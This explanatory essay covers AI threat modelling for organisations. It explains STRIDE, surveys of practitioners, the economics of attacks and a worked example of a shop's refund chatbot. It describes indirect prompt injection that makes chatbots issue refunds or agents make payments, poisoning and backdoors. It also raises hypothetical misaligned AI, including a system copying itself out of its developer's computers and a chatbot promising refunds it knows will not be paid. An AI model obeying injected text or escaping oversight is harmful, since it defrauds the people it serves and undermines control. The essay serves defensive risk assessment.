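# Turning AI Threat Models from Research into Frameworks that Organisations Can Use

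## What a threat model is, in research and in an organisation

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before any harm occurs, what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. It comes from computer security, where engineers use it to find weaknesses in a design while the design is still easy to change. People now also apply it to artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots that can spend money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities in an AI model or system and anticipating how it could cause harm, through an attacker, a misuser or otherwise.

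The term "threat model" has two meanings. In *Who Are “We”?*, Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, distinguishes them by the length of the answer to the question "What's your threat model?" In the older sense, a few words are enough, and a cryptographer can reply "a network attacker". In the newer sense, the answer includes diagrams, lists of threats and mitigations, and tables that link them.

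### The researcher's threat model

Research on attacks against AI mostly uses an expanded form of the older sense. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out what a threat model in this sense should contain. They study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a machine learning system to make a mistake, and they wrote the paper because other researchers kept breaking published defences soon after they appeared. They treat the threat model as part of the defence. It defines the conditions under which the defence should hold, through assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

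An attacker may want any wrong answer or a specific one. For example, the maker of a malicious program wants a detector to classify it as harmless. Getting a harmless program flagged as malicious does not help the maker, so the defender may leave that goal out of the threat model.

Capabilities need a limit, because an attacker who can do anything can simply rewrite the model. Most papers on adversarial examples allow only small changes. If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $\mathcal{D}$ a measure of the distance between them, the attacker may use any $x'$ for which $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that the researcher fixes in advance. Under one common choice of $\mathcal{D}$, no pixel of an image may change by more than $\epsilon$. With a limit in place, robustness has an exact definition, for instance

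$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') \leq \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

The formula gives the average error of the model $f$, measured by a loss function $L$, when each input $x$ with correct answer $y$ is altered in the permitted way that most damages the model's output. A lower number means a more robust model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything about it, black-box attackers know little or nothing and may only be able to send it queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, similar to an encryption key, provided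 it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

This precision makes a defence refutable. If a paper claims protection against changes up to size 1.5 on a stated measure, a successful attack within that limit refutes the claim, but one that needs a change of size 3 does not. The precision also makes the threat model less realistic. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model is "highly limited", and they doubt that the often-cited example of an attacker who fools self-driving cars with doctored road signs matters much in practice, since such an attacker may have little to gain financially. They still defend the model, arguing that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

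### The organisation's four questions

A researcher may specify the attacker, but an organisation has to deal with whichever attackers turn up. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists what the organisation should find out: the attacker's motive, goal, skill and equipment, the immediate impact of an attack, and the longer-term cost in repairs, lost customers and fines.

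Practitioners commonly arrange this work around four questions, whose wording Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*:

1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, often with a diagram.
2. "What can go wrong?" The team looks for threats to that system.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team chooses a response to each threat.
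4. "Did we do a good job?" The team checks its own analysis.

The first question in Shostack's textbook, as reproduced in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, was "What are you building?" Shostack now warns against "building" because it suggests that a team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts, when changes are cheapest in the parts the team is still working on. The second question is deliberately loose, so that people who know no security jargon can answer it. In answer to the third, a team can reduce a risk, remove it (by dropping a feature, say), transfer it to someone else such as an insurer, or accept it. The fourth began as a mechanical check on whether the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed them as tasks, and later included whether the team would do the exercise again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners,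 instead asks whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack thinks this wording suits beginners but takes attention away from the long run.

Shostack has also come to regret the word "we", because it implies that the people asking the questions built the system, and often they did not. Shostack gives the example of a smart lock in a home with an abusive partner. The usual methods treat a device's administrator as trustworthy. If the abuser has the administrator's password, the lock's security features help the abuser, and may even send the abuser a warning when the victim tries to reset the lock.

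Organisations that use AI can have limited knowledge of their own tools. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A company that rents a language model can describe its own software in detail, but it has to trust the supplier about much of the model's training.

### The basic vocabulary, on one example

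Suppose an online furniture shop uses a chatbot to handle customer emails. The chatbot runs on a language model that the shop rents from a provider. It reads each email, looks up the order, writes a reply, and can refund up to £50 without approval.

ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US government glossary, repeats NIST's definition of an asset as anything that has value to an organisation. The shop's assets include its money, its customers' addresses and its reputation.

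A threat is something that could cause an asset to be lost or damaged. Here, a fraudster might write an email that gets the chatbot to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. Official definitions vary widely. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* collects more than twenty, including one that defines it as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which most people would call risk.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The chatbot cannot reliably distinguish the shop's instructions from the sentences in a customer's email, and the fraudster exploits this weakness.

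The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering, and a hazard doesn't require an attacker. Bengio and colleagues use the term broadly, for any event or activity that could cause harm. Safety engineers often use it more narrowly, for a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. The shop is in such a state whenever the chatbot can send refunds that nobody checks against the delivery records. A fraudster can then cause a loss, and so can an honest customer whose confusing email the chatbot misreads.

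Risk combines the likelihood of a loss with its severity. If the shop expects thirty false refunds a year at £40 each, its expected loss is £1,200 a year. If the shop raises the refund limit to £5,000, the threat and the vulnerability stay the same, but the risk becomes far larger.

A safeguard prevents, detects or limits a threat. Requiring a person to approve refunds above £20 prevents some of the fraud, a daily report of unusual refunds detects it, and a cap on the day's total limits the damage. Security standards usually call such measures "controls".

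### Drawing the system and going through STRIDE

To answer the first question, teams often draw a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, the parties outside it and the data flows between them. For the shop, the outside parties are the customers and the model provider. The processes are the mail reader, the chatbot and the refund service. The stores are the order database, the mail archive and the file containing the chatbot's standing instructions from the shop (its system prompt). Arrows show email coming in, order details passing to the chatbot, text going to the provider and back, and refund commands going out. The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data crosses between parties that trust each other to different degrees. One is where customer email enters, and another is where the shop's data leaves for the provider.

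Even this small drawing shows an unbroken line of arrows from a stranger's keyboard, through the chatbot, to the shop's bank account.

Drawing a diagram of a system can also help correct a research threat model. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Shostack looked at a Microsoft list of attacks on machine learning. In one entry, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a classifier labels a normal scan abnormal. The attack was listed as requiring no special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and disagreed. Anyone may be able to alter a copy of the image, but only someone with permission to write to the hospital's image store can get the altered copy to the classifier.

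For the second question, the best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six types of threat. A team goes through the diagram and asks which of the six could occur at each element and each arrow.

| Threat type | Meaning | In the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster writes from an address that resembles a customer's and asks where the parcel is going |
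| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone edits the delivery records that the chatbot looks up |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies having cancelled an order, and the shop kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Data reaching people who have no right to it | The chatbot puts one customer's address in a reply to another |
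| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of very long emails use up the month's budget for the rented model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | An email makes the chatbot issue a refund that the sender has no authority to order |

The types overlap, and arguing about which one a threat belongs to is usually a waste of time. A greater worry for AI is that an analysis may miss some threats entirely. Shostack would not expect analysts using STRIDE to find the altered X-ray without special training, which is one reason others have since written AI versions of the checklist.

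### Attacks that are particular to AI

Five attacks come up constantly in the literature. Vassilev and colleagues define all of them, and Breier and colleagues cover the first four.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to plant errors or hidden behaviour in the model. In evasion, the attacker alters only the input to a trained model, as with the X-ray, so that the model gives a wrong output.

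Model extraction means learning a model's design or internal parameters, often by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. That can be harmful in itself. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the model reads it in a web page or document while working for someone else. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Databases had a similar flaw, which let attackers type commands into web forms, and programmers learned to fix it by keeping commands and data apart. An opinion piece in Infosecurity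 Magazine argues that language models are unlikely to get as complete a fix, because following instructions in ordinary language is what makes them useful. The shop therefore needs to plan for some malicious emails to work.

### Attacks, misuse and the system's own behaviour

The AI system is the target in all five of these attacks. Two other kinds of threat also belong in an organisation's analysis, and they differ in where they originate.

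In misuse, a person uses the system to harm others, for example by having a chatbot write fraudulent emails. In the remaining family, the harm comes from the system's own behaviour, with no ill-meaning person involved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on severe risks from very capable AI, divides this family into mistakes and misalignment. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause, for example when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, in a deliberately broad sense of "knowingly". A small case would be a shop's chatbot that has learned that complaints close faster when it promises a refund, and promises refunds that it has the information to know the shop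 will not pay. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system in time to prevent serious harm.

The division is useful because the safeguards differ. Shah and colleagues address misuse by restricting who can reach dangerous capabilities and monitoring how people use them. They rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to deal with mistakes. They first try to prevent misalignment by training the model well, then apply an approach from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. They also describe structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. Changing any one of these would not prevent such risks, so a single organisation's threat model can do little about them.

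The families overlap. A user may attack a model's restrictions (a "jailbreak") to misuse the model, and Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. An organisation should record such a case under every family that applies, since the case will probably need safeguards from each.

### The steps from a published threat to a working list

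Suppose the shop's security manager reads a paper on indirect prompt injection. The manager first draws a diagram of the system, which shows that email from strangers reaches a program that can pay out money. Next, the team looks for threats using STRIDE, published threat catalogues or, for hazards that need no attacker, a method such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The false refund is one of perhaps forty threats they find. The team then ranks them, a step the four questions leave implicit, because a small shop can't address them all at once. It chooses safeguards for those near the top and writes down which risks it accepts. Last, it assigns each risk to a named person, sets a review date and records all of this in a risk register, the organisation's working list of its risks. The review may come early if the shop raises the refund limit or the provider replaces the model.

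## Why published threat models seldom reach practitioners

Researchers published more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, according to *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021), but most organisations have done little about these attacks. In a survey from the same period, almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

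That figure matches the findings of *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), for which a Microsoft team interviewed 28 organisations. (Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning and defences against them.) At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, though elsewhere the paper gives 25 out of 28. All 28 called the security of AI important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, said of attacks on models: "This [adversarial ML] looks futuristic".

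Ignorance is the obvious explanation, as only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of the subject. But the analyst may also have been right. A published threat model can fail to reach a company because it describes somebody else's situation, and training the company's staff would not fix that. Even a threat model that fits the company perfectly can go unread if nobody there has the job of reading it.

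### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared researchers' assumptions about attackers with conditions at real companies. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work on AI in industry completed their anonymous questionnaire. Many of its 43 questions were about whether someone outside the company can access the training data, query the model, see its outputs or obtain the model itself.

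The researchers compared the replies with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks: poisoning, evasion, model extraction (which they call model stealing), membership inference, backdoors and attribute inference. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern that later triggers an answer the attacker has chosen. In attribute inference, the attacker uses the model's internal parameters to work out a property of the training data, such as the proportion of women in it.

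| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Internal parameters of the model | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The rows add up to less than 100% because the survey also included an option for access limited to employees and clients, and because some respondents skipped questions. Across all four parts, 32.8% of respondents let outsiders only send queries and see the answers, 25.1% gave them no access, and 1.8% gave them full access.

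Grosse and colleagues found that all six threat models matched some systems, but the more demanding attacks had far fewer possible targets. The access an attacker needs existed in 34.6% of cases for black-box evasion, 35.3% for model stealing, and 37.3% for membership inference. For the more demanding attacks, the figures were 4.1% for white-box evasion, 4.7% for backdoors planted directly in the training data, and 4.8% for attribute inference.

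The survey also found that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker could alter even more. Fewer than 11% of respondents took between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources, where a stranger could tamper with it. They tended to take either a large share or none. Similarly, eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, yet only 4.8% of respondents set a query limit in that range. Limits below 100 and no limit at all were more common, at roughly 15.5% each.

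This second result shows less than it may seem to, because an attack that takes 800 queries also works against every system with a looser limit, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000. A practitioner therefore mostly needs one number from the paper, the query count, to compare with the company's own limit. A company without a limit can add one fairly easily, but Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on it because someone can remove it just as easily.

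Attackers may also be able to influence training data that a company keeps inaccessible. About 17% of respondents who restricted access to their data still drew more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant material and wait for the company to collect it. Nearly half of all respondents (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data, and the third-party model could already contain a backdoor.

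The figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the sample leans towards Europe and North America. Respondents could only report the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher. The researchers wanted people who handle models or data directly, so they left out anyone who worked only with a ready-made tool such as ChatGPT. That rules out a furniture shop with a rented chatbot, and the gap matters more today than it did in 2023.

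### The model and the system around it

Even when a paper makes the right assumptions about access, it may cover only a small part of what the company runs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that the vast majority of studies examine a neural network in isolation. Its security evaluation of a widely deployed machine learning product found that crafting adversarial examples was only one of the methods open to an attacker.

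Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made the same complaint with more evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would shift the model's output. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use gradients to find a tiny change that fools the model, and much of the research depends on them. The team, from universities and companies, read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Experiments in 63% of the papers used images. Only 5% of the papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have been active for decades. One paper in five included experiments on a real system.

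The first of the team's three case studies shows what a real system can look like. Researchers who study spam filters usually picture one classifier that reads a post, blocks or allows it, and thereby tells the spammer at once whether the trick worked. At Facebook, a post has to get past four layers:

1. Automation: is a script or a bot doing this?
2. Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
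3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer, for example by acting unusually fast?
4. Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

The classifiers that researchers often attack are mostly in the fourth layer. A spammer who plans to send thousands of test posts, as in a typical black-box attack, has to get them past the first layer, which is there to stop bulk posting. A spammer who fails doesn't learn which layer stopped them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle that only people can solve, or wait and watch. One co-author worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so this is the defender's own account of its design. It gives no figure for how much spam still gets through.

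The system around the model can also let an attacker in. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that resizes an image before it reaches the model. The attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different one when the system shrinks it. The attack succeeds even though the model labels the shrunken picture correctly, so a threat model that covers only the model would miss it.

### Whether the attack pays

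The other two case studies concern cost, since criminals also work within budgets. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, for the kinds of attacks that researchers study. In August 2022 the database held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched a search for "evasion" and six matched a search for "adversarial machine learning".

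The researchers then studied a security company that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a well-known brand to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not classify 9,174 pages with confidence and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these, until they had 100 pages that someone might have altered to evade the detector. The alterations were simple. On 25 pages the attacker had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 the logo was blurry, and on 20 the attacker had cropped something. Others left out the logo or misspelt a telltale word, as in "Passwrd". Phishers have used such tricks against text-reading software for decades.

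The researchers concluded that these attackers had probably not computed gradients. They couldn't be certain, because nobody can tell from a finished page how it was made, and Apruzzese and colleagues ended their conference talk on the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample was also limited to pages that left the detector unsure. A highly successful adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have seen it.

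The third case study is a 2021 competition. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score. Researchers usually judge how demanding an attack is by counting its queries, and by that measure the winners, with 320, easily beat the third-placed contestant, with 608. But the winners were two specialists who finished on the last day of a 42-day contest, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see what their rivals would do, so the days overstate their effort. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, most of them probably automated with little human work. Which of these attacks was easiest depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or skilled people. Of the 88 papers in the review, three gave a cost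 in money, and none counted human effort.

Practitioners reason in much the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2022 online exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example takes much less work than engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. Berlin also asked why Sophos should prioritise this attack when so many attacks that are more common already get past detection.

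Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this attitude into a calculation. A robust model costs more to train and usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the developer gives up to make the model robust. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then make equally many errors when

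$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad z = pA$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the cost of the extra training. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not use robust models and should rely on cheaper safeguards, such as asking for a credit card at sign-up or manually checking a random sample of predictions.

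The conclusion depends on the assumption, acknowledged in the paper, that all errors cost the same. A bank may recover a loan it wrongly approved for an honest borrower, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by the same calculation the robust model remains worthwhile until its accuracy falls to about 86%.

Raff and colleagues also rate the main types of attack for an average company. They consider evasion by an outsider realistic, model theft and the extraction of private data solvable with existing techniques, and poisoning unrealistic or impractical. These ratings are their own judgement, and Grosse and colleagues' survey casts doubt on the one for poisoning, because many of the companies surveyed train on public data.

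Their best argument is that an attacker often has an easier way to the same result. Someone who could break into a hospital's systems to alter a scan could simply change the patient's record. They apply this test to eight well-known "real-world" attacks, and several look much weaker. In one, researchers had copied a commercial translation service for a single pair of languages. A thief who wanted all hundred or more languages would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times and might as well build a translation service from scratch. An attack on the antivirus product Cylance passes the test. Outsiders took the product apart and found pieces of text that made it treat a program as harmless, which they could then paste into malware. Anyone could buy the product and study it, so a robust model was one of the few defences that would have helped.

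*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), another critical look at evasion, reviews documented cases and finds that attackers commonly start by looking for a way to get feedback from the model on unlimited attempts. About one in six of the companies in Grosse and colleagues' survey offered this.

### What practitioners know

A company can make such calculations only if someone there knows the attacks exist. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited on a freelancing site without mentioning security. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. The researchers found three barriers.

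The first obstacle was that the interviewees had no reason to learn about attacks on AI models and little material to learn from. They learned what a project, compliance course or degree required, and these attacks hardly ever came up. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Those who did come across the subject usually found it in research papers, which they struggled to read and struggled even more to apply, or in podcasts and blog posts, which covered attacks more than defences. One interviewee complained that papers "directly step inside the concept at high level" without explaining where anyone would use it.

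The second barrier was that the practitioners could not assess their own risk. They tested their models for accuracy, and sometimes for odd inputs, but none of them monitored a model for attacks. Some who knew about the attacks misunderstood what an attacker needs. An attacker can find adversarial examples by sending queries through a model's public interface, but one practitioner whose company offered such an interface believed that an attacker would first have to break into its internal systems. Another trusted their company's security team to stop any attacker before they reached the model, although a client with legitimate access might be able to extract private data. Both knew the name of an attack but not the assumptions about access in the original papers.

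Kumar and colleagues had found similar misplaced trust three years earlier. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were secure against these attacks because large companies had published them. Some organisations that rented their models expected the provider to secure them.

The newest survey on the subject, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), questioned only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. With 12 people and several comparisons, either result could easily be due to chance. In a second study, 15 students tried two hacking exercises, one of which was to feed a bakery's chatbot bad data until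 it misclassified a cookie. Nearly all the students had done such exercises before, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from them. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security.

Knowledge of AI security may change practitioners' concerns without changing their practices. Grosse and colleagues tested whether respondents who knew more gave outsiders less access to their data and models, and found no relationship. They suspect that business models and the type of application matter more. A company that sells answers from its model, for example, has to let outsiders query it regardless of how much its engineers know about security.

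### Whose job it is

The third barrier Mink and colleagues found was how companies divide work and set priorities. When they asked who was responsible for protecting models, one interviewee answered, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security". Others named the security team, the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company. A few had taken precautions on their own initiative, such as removing private information from a dataset because it seemed the right thing to do.

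The division of labour makes some attacks easy to overlook. With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the data during collection, and the damage appears only once the model is in use. Different teams often handle those two stages, and several interviewees did not know what the other teams did. Some assumed that data from a client or another department was safe, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

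Defences also compete with other work for time and money. One interviewee said projects left "no time nor energy" for them, and another guessed that the necessary experts would cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences reduce accuracy, and another interviewee said a bank would not accept that because it would lose money. A defence contractor was the exception. Its team saw attacks all the time and insisted on protection, even though clients seldom asked for it.

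Interviews with twenty-one freelancers cannot show how common these barriers are, and Mink and colleagues do not claim that they can. But the interviews do complicate the economic argument. Apruzzese and colleagues, like Raff and colleagues, describe companies as weighing costs when they choose to ignore attacks on their models, yet hardly anyone interviewed had weighed them. Ignoring the attacks may well be right for many companies anyway.

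### The case for studying unlikely attacks

Despite this criticism, researchers have a good reason to study attacks that nobody has yet carried out. They hope to find weaknesses before criminals do. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out a more capable attacker in future, and Raff and colleagues see value in "lab" threat models for learning what AI models can and cannot do.

The record of real attacks is also likely to be incomplete. Mink and colleagues point out that such attacks are hard to detect and that few organisations look for them. They list some early known cases. Attackers poisoned the malware detector of VirusTotal, a service that scans files, so that it flagged harmless files as malicious. Others fooled the facial recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers.

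An attacker does not need gradients to exploit a weakness that researchers used gradients to find, because the weakness is the same however the attacker searches for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection about gradients by modelling an attacker who instead tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

However, acting on early warnings wastes money when most of the predicted attacks never happen. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that in 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. In 2022 they found nothing close to that share. A security manager who had acted on the forecast would have had less money to spend on defending against phishing.

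Prompt injection is a fair test of the reply because it has gone from a researcher's demonstration to something people find on ordinary websites. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues gave their 28 organisations a list of attacks that did not include prompt injection and asked which would hurt most. The most similar attack listed was perhaps "reprogramming", in which an attacker makes a model do a job its owner never intended, and none of the organisations chose it.

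Researchers are still demonstrating new versions of indirect prompt injection. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and another poisoned an agent's memory. Attackers are now using the technique too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the same month that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The hidden text Zscaler found is evidence of attempted attacks, but it doesn't show how many agents have paid.

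In a case from December 2026, Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. The company now says it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Few organisations would have listed a large cloud provider as a potential attacker.

A company that dismissed the researchers' warning about prompt injection as academic would have been wrong. But the critics were right about the method, because the attacker writes ordinary sentences and computes no gradients. In the indirect version, the attacker doesn't need an account with the company that runs the model. Grosse and colleagues had asked for more research on attackers in almost that position, who can supply an input but can't see the model or its answers.

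The success of prompt injection suggests what to look for in a warning, though it doesn't vindicate every unlikely attack in the literature. Prompt injection was easy to carry out from the start, developers had no complete fix for it, and companies kept giving the affected models more to do, such as reading email and spending money. There is much less reason to worry about an attack that needs a stolen copy of the model and a month of expert work.

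Expert work may not stay expensive, though. Berlin's argument in 2022 depended on the cost of building an attack tool, and AI systems can now write much of that software. The competition's winners needed two specialists with deep knowledge of web pages, but language models supply that kind of knowledge cheaply. The evidence that AI has already made attacks on models cheaper is mostly indirect. Criminals' work on injection tools also suggests that attacks may become cheaper, because people without the skill to build a tool can use one once it exists. An organisation that rejects a threat because of the attacker's costs should record its estimate and revisit it, since the estimate could go out of date quickly.

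### Which of the older findings still hold

The finding that attackers prefer simple tricks has held up well. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. This is weak confirmation, because the paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues and reports no new search. Its explanation is still convincing: real intruders cannot see the detector's gradients, and it is easier to make simple changes blindly.

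The argument for looking at the whole system is stronger now than in 2020, when it was mainly about what happens to an image before and after a classifier processes it. With an AI agent, the rest of the system includes the websites it reads, the accounts it can use and the payments it can make, and the damage from a prompt injection depends almost entirely on these.

The 2023 access figures are probably still a reasonable guide for a company that trains its own classifier on its own data, but a poor one for companies that use language models, because the questions were about who can query a model. A company might truthfully answer that no outsider can query its internal assistant, even though the assistant reads email from outsiders.

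The remark that attacks on AI look futuristic is out of date for anyone whose model reads text from strangers. It is much harder to say whether companies have become better prepared since 2020. Kumar and colleagues' interviews are six years old, Mink and colleagues' are at least three, and Kakkad and colleagues' 12 respondents are too few to show a trend. Of the threats in the STRIDE checklist, those 12 respondents were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. The furniture shop's false refund is a case of elevation of privilege.

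## What makes a threat framework usable for risk assessment

Suppose the furniture shop has accepted that some malicious emails will work, and now wants a method for finding the threats to its chatbot and deciding what to do about them. It needs more than a long list of threats. In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) include checking whether the safeguards were put in place as part of the goal. Seven properties largely determine whether a framework gets an organisation that far, and a team can test each one on its own work.

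| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| It describes the organisation's own system | An engineer who runs the system can follow one real request through the diagram without correcting it |
| Each threat leads to an asset, a loss and a safeguard | A colleague who missed the meeting can name all three for any five threats on the list |
| It separates urgent threats from minor ones | If there is money for only three safeguards, the document shows which three to buy |
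| The team knows its gaps | The document lists what the team left out and what it assumed |
| Different analysts reach similar results | Two people work separately on the same part of the system, and most of their top threats match |
| The organisation can bear the cost | The team repeats the exercise at the next big change without an order from above |
| The team can update it | After a change such as a higher refund limit, someone can find every affected threat within an hour |

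There is little evidence on these properties, and most of it comes from experiments with STRIDE on ordinary software, although researchers also ran a trial of methods for AI systems in 2026. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) point out in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies examine how organisations do threat modelling, even though it counts as best practice.

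### A threat that a team can act on

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compares two teams at a vehicle manufacturer that analysed the same system. The system lets a driver or technician download software to a phone and install it on the vehicle's electronic control units through a WiFi dongle. One team used STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts decide which assets matter most before they look for threats.

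Both teams noticed that the phone app could leak data. The STRIDE team wrote: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team talked through a feasible attack and recorded which data an attacker could collect and what they could then reach with it.

The researchers accepted a threat as correct only if the team had put it in the right place on the diagram, found a realistic attack or weakness, and not contradicted its own assumptions. Of the STRIDE team's 27 threats, 15 contained too little information to judge, compared with none of the eSTRIDE team's 13. The vagueness may have done limited harm, since 13 of the 15 were minor, but the researchers rated one as high priority, and the eSTRIDE team had described that threat correctly.

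The shop could make the same mistake. Here is the fraudster's email from earlier, written so that nobody can act on it:

> Prompt injection: attackers could manipulate the AI into unauthorised actions. Severity: high. Safeguard: improve AI security.

All of this is true, and someone could have copied it from a catalogue without ever looking at the shop's diagram. A version that a team can use is longer:

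> A customer whose order arrived safely sends an email containing text that makes the chatbot order a refund. The text enters through the mail reader. The chatbot sends the command to the refund service, which pays up to £50 without checking anything, and the shop loses the money. The safeguard is to have the refund service pay automatically only if the warehouse has logged a return or the courier has reported the parcel lost, and pass every other request to a member of staff. To test this, the shop sends the chatbot twenty such emails about orders that arrived safely and confirms that no money goes out.

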